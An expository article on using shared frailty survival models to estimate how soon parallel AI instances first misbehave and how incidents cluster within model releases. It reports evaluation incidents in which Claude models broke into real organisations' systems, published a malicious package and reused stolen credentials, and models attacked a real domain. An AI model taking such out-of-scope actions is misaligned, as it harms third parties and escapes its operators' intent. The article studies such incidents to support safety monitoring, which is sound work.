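# Shared frailty survival models for time to first misbehavior across parallel AI instances

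## Measuring the time until an AI instance first misbehaves

A shared frailty model is a statistical model of how long members of a group go before some event happens to them, used when they share an unmeasured factor that raises or lowers their risk, as with patients of the same hospital. It belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. Demographers adopted the word "frailty" in 1979 for hidden differences in how likely people are to die.

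AI developers face the same kind of question. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model for a month, each on its own job, and in the second week one copy logs into a server with a password it had no permission to use. Should the company expect more trouble from the other 999? If the copies fail independently at a known rate, the incident doesn't change what the company should expect from the others, but if the copies share a flaw, the incident is evidence of a flaw that the other 999 also have.

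The difference is large even when the average risk stays the same. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving during the month, so the company should expect one incident. If the copies are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives the limits for copies that are not independent. In this example, the chance could be as low as 0.1%, if all the copies misbehave or none do, and as high as 100%, if exactly one always does.

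An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task, context and tools. A release is one set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces. All instances of a release share the same weights.

### What counts as the event

A misbehavior event is the first action by an instance that meets a stated definition of acting against its operator's intent. Definitions vary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". Other analysts might require that the agent broke a rule or caused damage.

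The number of recorded events can depend heavily on how misbehavior is defined. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic instead attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, which it called misalignment. A count of only alignment failures in the same transcripts would therefore have been zero in July and six in September.

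The definition must also specify whether failed attempts count. If a firewall stops an instance from reaching a forbidden server, no harm follows, but the instance still tried. Bouke writes the chance of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt as *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the action through. Only 23 of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in that audit distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones. For a study of what instances of one release have in common, the attempt is probably the better event to measure, since a count of effects partly depends on how well the environment blocks actions.

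The next step is to date the event, and *DreamGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for agents, has a workable rule for this. Its annotators mark the earliest proposed action that would by itself cause a concrete hazard. If the record does not reliably show that step, they keep the run in the overall counts but leave it out of the timing measures.

An analysis of first events discards whatever happens afterwards. In one of the Anthropic runs, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that had installed the package to enter a security company's database. A first-event analysis records all of this as one event with one time, just as it would a single forbidden login. It also omits severity, which METR scores by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and by what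 it did to avoid detection. Discarding later events also loses information about frailty. Balan's doctoral thesis, *Advances in frailty models* (2018), describes a version of the model for repeated events, in which the number of events carries most of that information. The main reason to stop at the first event is that later events are harder to compare across instances. Once an instance has misbehaved, its operator may shut it down, and if it keeps running, its own misconduct is part of its context.

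### Exposure and the choice of clock

Exposure is the time, steps, tokens or tasks during which an instance was under observation and could have misbehaved. Anthropic's first review found the event in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A further search found a seventh run. Anthropic then widened its scan to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe, which puts the rate at about one in 69 million. The rate is about one in 1.3 million if we count only the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic first pass flagged for signs of internet access. A transcript in which the instance had no route to an outside system adds no exposure for this event, so including it makes the rate look smaller.

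Time to first misbehavior can be measured in runs or in turns, where a turn is one round of output from the model and response from its surroundings. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the company that built the tests, reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Counting runs shows little more than that the incidents are rare. Counting turns gives an even lower rate and also shows that the incidents usually come late, so a test that stopped every run at 50 turns would have missed most of them.

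Hours and steps can also give different results when a model's running speed changes. If a provider doubles the speed, each instance takes twice as many steps per hour, so if the risk per step stays constant, the risk per hour doubles even though the model is the same. Steps or tokens seem the natural choice when the risk comes from the instance's own decisions. Hours make more sense when it comes from something external that changes with calendar time, such as a password that stays exposed until somebody notices. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead measures time as the number of responses one must draw from a model before an unsafe one appears.

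Researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring the time until an instance first misbehaves. Bouke found 17 units across the 102 evaluations, including tool calls and minutes. A rate per tool call cannot be compared with a rate per minute without knowing how many calls the agent makes per minute.

### Hazard and censoring in five instances

The table gives an invented example: five instances of one release, two of which misbehave.

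| Instance | Hours observed | Steps taken | Why observation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1,800 | Misbehavior event |
| B | 40 | 2,400 | Study closed |
| C | 31 | 6,200 | Misbehavior event |
| D | 40 | 3,600 | Study closed |
| E | 27 | 1,000 | Task finished |
| Total | 150 | 15,000 | 2 events |

Instances B, D and E are right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before any of them misbehaved. If they would ever have misbehaved, the first time would have come after the last recorded hour.

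Three functions describe data of this kind. The survival function S(t) is the probability that an instance gets past time t without an event. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among instances that have not yet had it. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t, and it determines the survival function by S(t) = exp(−H(t)). When time is counted in steps, the hazard is the probability that the event occurs at a given step if it has not occurred before.

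If the hazard is constant, its estimate is the number of events divided by the total exposure. Here that is 2/150, or one event per 75 hours. Over a 24-hour job the cumulative hazard is 24 × 2/150 = 0.32, and the chance of getting through the job without an event is exp(−0.32), about 73%.

The censored instances account for 107 of the 150 hours but none of the events. Leaving them out would give a rate of 2/43, or one event per 21.5 hours, and make the release look more than three times as dangerous. Treating every ending as a failure would give 5/150, or one event per 30 hours. The second mistake is common in published evaluations, since 79 of the 102 in Bouke's audit do not distinguish an agent that ran out of budget from one that failed.

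Censoring is harmless only when the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of misbehavior. A limit fixed in advance meets this condition. If the operator had shut E down because its behavior was starting to look odd, the estimated risk would be too low. Bouke models finishing a task and giving up safely as endings that compete with misbehavior, because an agent that stops at an impossible task can no longer misbehave.

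The choice of time unit also changes the estimated survival of the same five instances. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates survival without assuming a constant hazard, by multiplying together the fractions of instances under observation that survive each event. When time is measured in hours, A's event occurs while all five instances are under observation and C's while three are, so estimated survival ends at 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. When time is measured in steps, E has already dropped out when A's event occurs at step 1,800, and only C is left when its own event occurs at step 6,200, so estimated survival ends at 3/4 × 0, or zero. Five instances are far too few for either estimate to mean much, but the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of unit.

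A constant hazard is a convenient first assumption, but it may well be wrong. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard for ordinary task failure in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, measuring time by how long a human would need for the task. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after a new analysis suggested that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Misbehavior may not follow either pattern. If its hazard changes over time, dividing events by exposure gives only an average over the period observed.

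### The shared frailty equation

So far the five instances have had one common hazard and no connection beyond it. The shared frailty model adds the connection. In the form that Balan gives, the hazard is

hᵢⱼ(t) = Zᵢ h₀(t) exp(βxᵢⱼ)

The left-hand side is the hazard at time t of instance j in group i. On the right, h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, a curve shared by every instance in every group. The term xᵢⱼ is a known feature of the instance, for example 1 if it has internet access and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β measures the strength of that feature's effect, so exp(β) is the hazard of an instance with internet access divided by the hazard of an otherwise identical instance in the same group without it.

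Zᵢ is the frailty of group i. Every instance in the group shares this value, so it has no subscript j. Nobody observes it directly. By convention, Z averages 1 across groups. Its variance, θ ("theta"), measures how much frailty differs between groups. At θ = 0, every group has Z = 1 and instances fail independently.

If the baseline hazard is one event per 10,000 hours and internet access doubles the hazard, then an instance with access in a group with Z = 3 has a hazard of 3 × 2 = 6 events per 10,000 hours. An instance in the same group without access has a hazard of 3.

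The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once Z is known, an event in one instance carries no information about another. But Z is unknown, and an early first incident among the 1,000 copies is more likely if Z is high. Such an incident therefore raises the estimate of Z and the expected hazard of the other 999, even though no copy has influenced another. The equation does not include contagion, in which one instance's event causes the hazard of others to rise, or a common shock, an outside event that makes many instances fail at about the same time.

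The single multiplier is a strong restriction because, as *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) points out, all hazards then have the same shape over time and differ only by a constant factor. The model therefore cannot fit one release that behaves well for 200 steps and badly afterwards together with another that is mildly unreliable throughout.

### What the group is

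The equation does not specify what kind of group i refers to. Below, i is a release by default, on the reasoning that a tendency trained into the weights is present in every copy. A group could also be an evaluation environment or a deployment, whose instances have the same instructions, permissions and tools. Each choice depends on an assumption about what the instances have in common, which can be wrong.

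Grouping by model release would have been a poor choice for Irregular's tests. The company gave a fictional target in one test a name that it later discovered matched a real domain, and models from several of its customers attacked the real site. Bouke's list of incidents in Irregular evaluations includes models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Grouping by release would make these look like separate incidents at separate companies, even though they came from the same environment and had the same cause.

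The source of clustering is harder to identify in the Anthropic runs, because four of the seven involved the same release, Claude Opus 4.7, on the same evaluation. The cluster could come from the shared weights or the shared environment. Changing the model while keeping the scenario fixed helps to separate the two. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are shares of runs with misbehavior, so they are evidence about grouping but not about timing. They suggest that the release matters even when a faulty environment provides the opportunity to misbehave.

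### Published work so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a shared frailty model fitted to the times at which AI instances misbehave. In the nearest work, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies a frailty model to task failure, with repeated runs of a task sharing its unknown difficulty. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) treats task difficulty the same way when modeling how long agents take to finish a task. The same mathematics can be used for instances grouped by model release, but the findings don't carry over, because a task's difficulty and a model's disposition to misbehave are different shared factors.

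Other researchers have timed failures without a frailty term. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials in which an agent could wait 20 steps for a larger reward or claim a smaller one early. They treated the first claim as the event and agents still waiting at the end as right-censored. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, measured how many rounds of pressure nine models withstood before abandoning a correct answer. Both studies measured inconsistency, which is quite different from misbehavior, and both entered the model's identity as a known factor, part of x in the equation above. This approach describes the models in the sample, whereas a frailty term treats them as draws from a wider population and so estimates how much the next release might differ from the last.

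Suitable data are scarce. Only 26 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined release any of their step-by-step records, and none reports everything needed to estimate how completion, safe stopping and misbehavior compete during a run.

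## The shared frailty model, step by step

The shared frailty equation gives an instance's hazard for a given value of Z, but nobody can observe Z, so an analyst has to average over its possible values to predict how often instances will misbehave. The arithmetic is simplest if Z follows a gamma distribution, which takes only positive values, and Balan notes that most frailty model theory concerns this case. Below, an instance "fails" when it first misbehaves, and its "siblings" are the other instances in its group.

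### Averaging over the unknown frailty

Let H be the cumulative hazard of an instance whose group has Z = 1. In a group with frailty Z, the cumulative hazard is ZH, so the chance of no event is exp(−ZH). The 24-hour job in the five-instance example had H = 0.32, so its chance of no event is 73% if Z = 1, 94% if Z = 0.2, and 56% if Z = 1.8. If half of all releases have Z = 0.2 and the other half have Z = 1.8, the average frailty is still 1, but the average chance of no event is 75%. Using the average frailty therefore slightly overstates the risk of an event.

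The gamma distribution extends this from two values of Z to a continuous range. With mean 1 and variance θ, its density is

f(z) = kᵏ z^(k−1) exp(−kz) / Γ(k), where k = 1/θ

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. When θ is small, nearly all groups have a frailty close to 1. When θ is large, many groups have a frailty near zero and a few have a very high one.

To average the chance of no event, multiply exp(−zH) by the density and integrate over all values of z:

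S = (kᵏ / Γ(k)) ∫ z^(k−1) exp(−(k + H)z) dz

The two exponentials have merged into one. The expression under the integral now has the same form as in the density, except that the exponent contains k + H instead of k. Because the density integrates to 1, we know that ∫ z^(k−1) exp(−kz) dz = Γ(k)/kᵏ. The new integral must then equal Γ(k)/(k + H)ᵏ. The gamma functions cancel, leaving (k/(k + H))ᵏ, or in terms of θ:

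S = (1 + θH)^(−1/θ)

This is the probability that an instance from a group of unknown frailty has no event. As θ approaches zero, this probability approaches exp(−H), the formula without frailty.

A whole group takes one more step. For a given Z, the model assumes that instances fail independently, so the chance that none of them fails is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives exp(−ZΣH), where ΣH is the sum of the cumulative hazards of all the instances in the group. This has the same form as before, so the same average gives

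S(group) = (1 + θΣH)^(−1/θ)

The instances may have different exposures, since each contributes whatever cumulative hazard it built up while under observation.

In the earlier example, 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving in a month, so ΣH is about 1. The chance of a month without incidents is exp(−1), or 37%, if the copies are independent, and 3^(−1/2), or 58%, if θ = 2. For a single copy, the chance is 99.9% in both cases. Short records of unrelated instances therefore contain almost no information about θ, while records of groups can contain a good deal.

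### Why the pooled hazard falls

The survival formula for one instance also determines the population hazard, the rate that an analyst sees after pooling instances from groups with different frailties. A hazard is the rate at which −log S increases over time. Here −log S = (1/θ) log(1 + θH(t)), and differentiating it gives

h(t) = h₀(t) / (1 + θH(t))

H(t) can only grow, so the denominator grows too. If every group has a constant hazard, the population hazard therefore falls over time. With a baseline of one event per 100 hours and θ = 2, the population hazard starts at the baseline, then falls to one event per 300 hours after 100 hours and one per 2,100 hours after 1,000 hours.

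The fall comes from selection. Instances in frail groups tend to fail early, so less frail groups make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose 500 instances come from a release with Z = 1.8 and 500 from a release with Z = 0.2, again with a baseline of one event per 100 hours. After 100 hours, about 83 of the first 500 and 409 of the second are still event-free. Their pooled hazard is 0.47 events per 100 hours, less than half the starting value of 1, although the hazard within each release has not changed.

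With gamma frailty, the frailties of instances that have not yet had an event also follow a gamma distribution, because multiplying the density by exp(−zH) only changes k to k + H in the exponent. This distribution has mean 1/(1 + θH), which is the factor in the population hazard, and variance θ/(1 + θH)². The surviving instances are therefore less frail on average than the original population, and their frailties vary less.

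Selection can even reverse a trend. In one of Balan's examples, the hazard within each group is t²/20, which keeps rising. With θ = 2, the formula gives a pooled hazard that peaks at about t = 3.9 and then declines. An observer who saw only the pooled curve might conclude that instances become less likely to misbehave after an early peak, when in fact each instance's hazard is still rising.

Demographers faced a version of this problem with human mortality. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (1979), developed life tables for populations whose members differ in inherent frailty. They concluded that standard methods, which ignore those differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. Frail people tend to die first, so a cohort's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one member's risk of death.

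Others had worked on the same problem. *Alternative Models for the Heterogeneity of Mortality Risks Among the Aged* (Manton, Stallard and Vaupel, 1986) describes a 1979 study by Keyfitz and Littman that split the population into uniform subgroups, whereas the frailty paper used a continuous variable. According to *The Deviant Dynamics* (1985), several researchers discovered the underlying mathematics independently.

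### Proschan's aircraft

Engineers had met the selection effect well before the word "frailty" came into use. Frank Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (*Technometrics*, 1963) examined failures of the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When Proschan pooled the times between failures across planes, the failure rate seemed to decline the longer a system had run since its last failure. Each plane's data, taken separately, fitted a constant rate, but that rate differed from plane to plane.

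Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh (1986), in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates*, summarize the data for 13 of the planes, which had 213 failures in 19,839 hours.

| Aircraft | Failures | Hours | Failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 623 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1,800 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14 | 1,832 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 15 | 1,819 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 1,297 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 639 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 23 | 2,201 | 10.4 |
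| 3 | 29 | 2,422 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 493 | 12.2 |
| 13 | 16 | 1,312 | 12.2 |
| 7 | 27 | 2,074 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 24 | 1,539 | 15.6 |
| 6 | 30 | 1,788 | 16.8 |

In the model, each plane is a group, and the intervals between its failures are the group's members, which share a frailty. The event here is a mechanical breakdown rather than AI misbehavior, and the same system fails repeatedly. But the data include the time of each failure and the plane it happened on, so they are relevant to both timing and grouping.

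The rates in the table are enough to reproduce the effect. If each plane fails at exactly its listed rate, the pooled hazard is about 11.9 failures per 1,000 hours just after a repair. It falls to about 8.6 among intervals that have lasted 300 hours, because those come disproportionately from the more reliable planes.

This calculation exaggerates the fall, since some of the spread in the table is luck. Aircraft 11's rate, the lowest, is based on only two failures. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh report that the planes differ significantly at about the 2% level, and they give a simple way to separate real differences from chance. The variance of the 13 rates is 14.9. Planes with identical true rates would show a variance of about 8.7 over these hours, so the remaining 6.2 is attributed to real differences. The average rate is 10.4, and dividing 6.2 by its square gives a θ of roughly 0.06. The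 aircraft data therefore show a real but mild frailty effect, far smaller than in the θ = 2 example above.

Manufacturers use the same selection effect when they "burn in" products. *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-in" Process* (Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer, 1966) describes batches in which a small percentage of defective items tends to fail soon after entering use. Running every item for a trial period exposes the defective ones, and the survivors are more reliable on average. The paper cites evidence of falling failure rates in semiconductors and airline electronics. For integrated circuits, the data available at the time suggested that the failure rate halved whenever the running time quadrupled.

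Burn-in works because each item has its own defects. It would do much less for 1,000 instances of one release, since they all have the same Z. Shutting down the instances that misbehave in the first week would leave each remaining instance just as dangerous. A trial period across several releases could still help an operator decide which release to keep.

A falling pooled hazard is also weak evidence of frailty on its own. Identical instances whose hazards each decline could produce exactly the same curve, and Balan points out that no amount of ungrouped data can separate the two explanations without strong assumptions about the baseline hazard. Proschan could separate them because each plane had failed more than once. The same ambiguity applies to the falling hazards researchers have found in AI agents' task failures.

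### Hazard ratios after pooling

Frailty also distorts comparisons between instances with different known features. Suppose that internet access doubles the hazard of an instance in every group at every moment. Hazards within groups are then proportional, meaning that their ratio stays at 2. An instance with access has a cumulative hazard of 2H by the time one without access has H, so its population hazard is 2h₀/(1 + 2θH), against h₀/(1 + θH) for the other. The pooled ratio is

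2 × (1 + θH) / (1 + 2θH)

This equals 2 at the start, when H = 0. With θ = 2, it falls to 1.2 when H reaches 1 and to 1.02 when H reaches 10. Selection again makes access seem to stop mattering, even though access doubles the risk throughout. Instances with access fail faster, so frail groups drop out of that half of the sample sooner. The remaining instances with access therefore come from sturdier groups than the remaining instances without it.

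Balan demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated subjects and two independent features, each of which multiplies the hazard by 2.72 per unit increase. A standard regression that includes both features recovers the effect of the first almost exactly. Omitting the second lowers that estimate to 2.02, and a test detects that the first feature's apparent effect declines over time. The omitted feature acts as an unmeasured frailty. It biases the estimate even though it is unrelated to the first feature, so randomly assigning the first feature would not remove the bias.

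This could mislead an operator evaluating a safeguard. Suppose a monitor halves the hazard in every group and θ = 2. The pooled hazard ratio of monitored to unmonitored instances starts at 0.5, but rises to 0.75 once H reaches 1 among the unmonitored instances, and 0.95 once H reaches 10. The operator might conclude that the monitor had stopped working and switch it off, which would immediately double the hazard of every instance it had covered. Balan describes the same problem in medicine, where taking patients off a useful treatment can look beneficial because the surviving untreated patients are less frail.

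Comparing instances within the same release avoids the distortion, provided the release is the group that shares a frailty. All the instances then have the same Z, which cancels out of the ratio.

### What one failure reveals about a sibling

The distinctive prediction of a shared frailty model is about pairs of instances. For two instances of the same release, A and B, the model predicts how B's hazard depends on what happened to A at a particular time. The cross-ratio compares B's hazard if A failed at that time with B's hazard if A was still event-free then.

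If A was still event-free, B's hazard is the baseline h₀ multiplied by m, the average frailty of groups in which both instances have survived that long. The variance of frailty among the same groups is v.

If A failed at that time, the average has to give more weight to frail groups. A group with Z = 3 is three times as likely to produce a failure at any given moment as a group with Z = 1, so it should count three times as much. Weighting each frailty by itself turns the average into E[Z²]/E[Z], which equals (m² + v)/m. Dividing by m gives the cross-ratio:

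CR = 1 + v/m²

With gamma frailty, m = 1/(1 + θC) and v = θ/(1 + θC)², where C is the sum of the two instances' cumulative hazards. The denominators cancel, and v/m² equals θ whatever the value of C. Therefore

CR = 1 + θ

B's hazard is 1 + θ times as high if A failed at a given time as if A had remained event-free past that time. This factor doesn't depend on when A failed, and it reflects only the information A's failure gives about Z.

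This result predates the frailty paper by a year. Clayton (1978), in *Model for association in bivariate life tables and its application in epidemiological-studies*, wanted to measure how chronic diseases run in families. Clayton's model assumes that one relative's risk is higher by a constant factor if the other fell ill at a given age than if the other was still healthy at that age. Rodríguez writes this factor as 1 + φ, which is 1 + θ here. Wienke explains in *Copula models* that this assumption leads to the same joint survival function as shared gamma frailty, though by a "radically different approach". Oakes extended the cross-ratio to other frailty distributions in 1989.

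An operator will often want a slightly different comparison, between a release with a past incident and one with none up to now. Balan credits Hougaard with an adjusted cross-ratio that makes this comparison. For gamma frailty, the ratio starts at 1 + θ and grows, because a sibling's survival until now is stronger evidence of a low Z than its survival to the date of the incident. Suppose θ = 2, A failed when its cumulative hazard was 0.1, and B's cumulative hazard has now reached 1. B's hazard is then about 4.7 times what it would be if A had also reached 1 without failing.

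Kendall's tau measures the dependence over the whole period with a single number. It is defined using two instances from each of two releases, matched so that each pair has one instance from each release. Tau is the probability that the same release fails first in both pairs, minus the probability that each release fails first in one pair. It is 0 if instances are independent and approaches 1 as the release comes to fully determine which instance fails first.

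With frailties Z₁ and Z₂ and otherwise identical instances, the first release fails first in a race with probability Z₁/(Z₁ + Z₂). Given the frailties, the two races are independent, so tau is the average of ((Z₁ − Z₂)/(Z₁ + Z₂))² over pairs of releases. This is four times the variance of the share Z₁/(Z₁ + Z₂). For gamma frailties that share follows a beta distribution with variance θ/(4(θ + 2)), so

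τ = θ/(θ + 2)

The table shows this for three values of θ, along with the proportion of releases whose frailty would be below 0.01, meaning a hazard less than a hundredth of the average.

| θ | Cross-ratio | Kendall's tau | Same release fails first in both races | Releases with Z below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 75% | 8% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.83 | 92% | 53% |

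At θ = 0.5, releases differ in risk, but nearly all of them carry an appreciable amount. At θ = 10, more than half carry almost no risk, while about 6% carry more than five times the average. The aircraft have a θ of about 0.06 and a tau of only 0.03. All three rows of the table are illustrations.

### Other distributions of frailty

The gamma distribution is popular mainly because it makes the integral easy. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh see no fundamental justification for choosing it over a lognormal-type curve, and Balan says it is almost impossible to know the true distribution in advance. But the choice matters because two distributions with the same θ can differ in when a sibling's failure is most informative and in whether some groups never fail.

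The formula CR = 1 + v/m² applies to any frailty distribution with a finite variance among the surviving groups, so it can show where the differences come from. They depend on how much the surviving groups' frailties still vary, relative to their average, as exposure builds up.

If frailty follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, its relative variation shrinks over time. The cross-ratio is 1 + θ/√(1 + 2θC), so at θ = 2 it falls from 3 at C = 0 to 1.3 at C = 10. According to Balan, the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of Z follows a normal curve, is virtually indistinguishable from the inverse Gaussian if the two have the same mean and variance. The lognormal has no closed formula for survival, so it requires numerical integration. Analysts like it because an unmeasured feature with a normal distribution would produce this kind of frailty.

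Hougaard introduced the positive stable distribution to frailty modeling in the 1980s. Its mean is infinite, so it can't be scaled to average 1, and θ is undefined. A parameter α between 0 and 1 replaces θ, and the survival function is exp(−H^α). Tau is 1 − α, but the dependence is concentrated at low exposure, where the cross-ratio is very large. The cross-ratio soon declines towards 1 as exposure grows. Balan calls this early dependence, in contrast to the late dependence of the gamma model, whose cross-ratio does not decline.

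Positive stable frailty also leaves hazards proportional after pooling. If access doubles the hazard within groups and α = 0.5, the pooled hazard ratio is √2, or about 1.41, at all times. Constant hazard ratios in pooled data therefore don't rule out strong dependence between instances.

A two-point distribution may describe AI releases more naturally if training either introduces a particular flaw or doesn't. Rodríguez gives the general joint survival function as a weighted sum of exponentials, one for each possible value of Z. In the earlier example with values of 0.2 and 1.8, the cross-ratio starts at 1.64, rises to 2.78 when C is about 1.4, and then falls to 1. It peaks in the middle because a failure is most surprising, and so most informative, when most of the surviving pairs belong to the sturdy release but some still belong to the frail one. The pooled hazard levels off at the sturdy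 release's rate, whereas with gamma frailty and a constant baseline it keeps falling towards zero.

None of these distributions allows a group to be immune, because each makes failure certain if the cumulative hazard grows without limit. A model that includes releases that would never misbehave in the defined way must give Z some probability of being exactly zero. One option is a compound Poisson distribution, in which a random number of hidden defects each add to Z, and a group with no defects has Z = 0. Another is a two-point distribution whose lower value is zero.

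When the frailty distribution has a mass at zero, a late failure is much more informative than an early one. Suppose 80% of releases are immune and the other 20% have Z = 5, which gives θ = 4. At the start, a failure makes a sibling's hazard 5 times as high as survival would. By the time C reaches 0.5, only about 2% of the surviving pairs belong to vulnerable releases, and the factor is about 50, because a failure means the release must be vulnerable. Balan shows that pooled hazard ratios can also cross 1. A feature that raises the hazard in every vulnerable group can then appear protective later on, because its vulnerable instances have already failed and mostly immune ones remain.

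| Distribution of Z | When a sibling's failure is most informative | Groups that never fail |
|---|---|---|
| Positive stable | Early, fading quickly | No |
| Inverse Gaussian | Early, fading slowly | No |
| Lognormal | Much like inverse Gaussian | No |
| Gamma | Equally at all times, so stronger late than in the rows above | No |
| Two-point, both values above zero | Early or midway, then fading to nothing | No |
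| With a mass at zero | Late, eventually growing without limit | Yes |

Wienke, Lichtenstein and Yashin (2003), in *A bivariate frailty model with a cure fraction for modeling familial correlations*, applied a model to breast cancer in which some people are not susceptible and the rest have gamma frailties. They also let relatives' frailties be correlated instead of identical. A similar change might suit releases trained from the same base model, which could have related flaws without having the same Z.

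The data may not be enough to choose between frailty distributions. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh fitted gamma, lognormal and heavier-tailed distributions to three sets of equipment failures and found no enormous differences in the results. Telling a gamma distribution with θ = 10 from one with a mass at zero would be even harder, since both imply that a large share of releases shows no events during any realistic period of observation. A developer with a dozen releases would be very unlikely to distinguish them, so it seems sensible to fit several distributions and see whether the conclusions change.

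A very large θ is also a reason to look for a feature the analyst didn't measure. One of Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh's data sets covers ten pump systems at a nuclear power plant, with failure rates that differ about fortyfold. The four systems with the longest records ran continuously, while the other six ran intermittently or on standby and mostly failed more often. Analyzing the two groups separately made the estimates much more consistent. Similarly, if some releases had been trained in a way that made them more prone to misbehave, recording the training method as a known feature would move part of the difference from Z to x.

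## What the model predicts about clusters of incidents

A company running 1,000 copies of a release will usually want to know how many are likely to misbehave, but the cross-ratio describes only two instances. Suppose the expected number of incidents over some period is μ for a release of average frailty, and therefore Zμ for a release with frailty Z. If each instance has a small chance of an event, the count for a known Z approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare, independent events in a fixed period. The analyst then averages this distribution over the possible values of Z.

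### How many incidents to expect

For a given frailty z, the Poisson chance of n incidents is exp(−zμ)(zμ)ⁿ/n!. Multiplying this by the gamma density and integrating over z works as it did for survival, except that the power of z is now higher by n. The result is the negative binomial distribution:

P(n) = Γ(n + k) / (Γ(k) n!) × (k/(k + μ))ᵏ × (μ/(k + μ))ⁿ, where k = 1/θ

At n = 0 this reduces to (1 + θμ)^(−1/θ), the earlier formula for a group with no events.

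The mean is μ and the variance is μ + θμ². The μ in the variance is ordinary Poisson variation, which would remain even if the operator knew Z. The θμ² is the variance of Zμ, because some releases have a higher expected count than others. For 1,000 instances with one expected incident a month, the distribution looks like this:

| Incidents in the month | θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
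| None | 37% | 58% | 79% |
| One | 37% | 19% | 7% |
| Two to nine | 26% | 23% | 11% |
| Ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Variance of the count | 1 | 3 | 11 |

A higher θ makes both a month with no incidents and a month with many more likely. Someone who judged releases by how often their first month passed without an incident would prefer the θ = 10 population, although all three populations have the same average number of incidents. When at least one incident occurs at θ = 10, the average number is 4.7, compared with 1.6 if instances are independent.

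Shared frailty makes incidents cluster within releases, but not in time. Balan describes the equivalent property for repeated events, which is that the rate of new events does not depend on past ones once Z is known. Suppose a frail release has ten incidents in a 30-day month. If the baseline hazard is constant, their times are like ten independent random draws from the month, whatever the value of Z. The chance that all ten fall within 24 hours of each other is about 1 in 2 trillion, so a burst like that would suggest contagion, a common shock or a baseline hazard with a sharp peak.

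### Updating the estimate of frailty

As a fleet runs, its record provides evidence about Z. Let d be the number of incidents so far and A the fleet's total cumulative hazard with Z set to 1. A is the number of incidents that a release of average frailty would be expected to have had by now. In the 1,000-copy example, A grows by about 1/30 a day.

As in the cross-ratio, each incident weights a frailty z by z itself, and the exposure weights it by exp(−zA). Applying both to the gamma density gives, apart from a constant,

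z^(k + d − 1) exp(−(k + A)z)

This is another gamma distribution, with mean (k + d)/(k + A). Substituting k = 1/θ gives the expected frailty after d incidents:

E[Z] = (1 + θd)/(1 + θA)

Balan gives the same formula, but uses θ for the inverse of the variance. *Survivor average causal effects for continuous time* (2019) derives it for individuals who can have two kinds of event that depend on the same frailty, and counts both kinds towards d. An operator could likewise count both blocked and successful attempts, if both depend on the same frailty.

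The expected frailty is above 1 only if d is greater than A, that is, if the release has had more incidents than an average release would have had. The table shows the expected frailty just before and just after the first incident, depending on the day it occurs.

| Day of first incident | A | θ = 2, before and after | θ = 10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.83 → 2.5 | 0.50 → 5.5 |
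| 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 → 1.8 | 0.23 → 2.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.33 → 1.0 | 0.09 → 1.0 |
| 150 | 5 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.02 → 0.22 |

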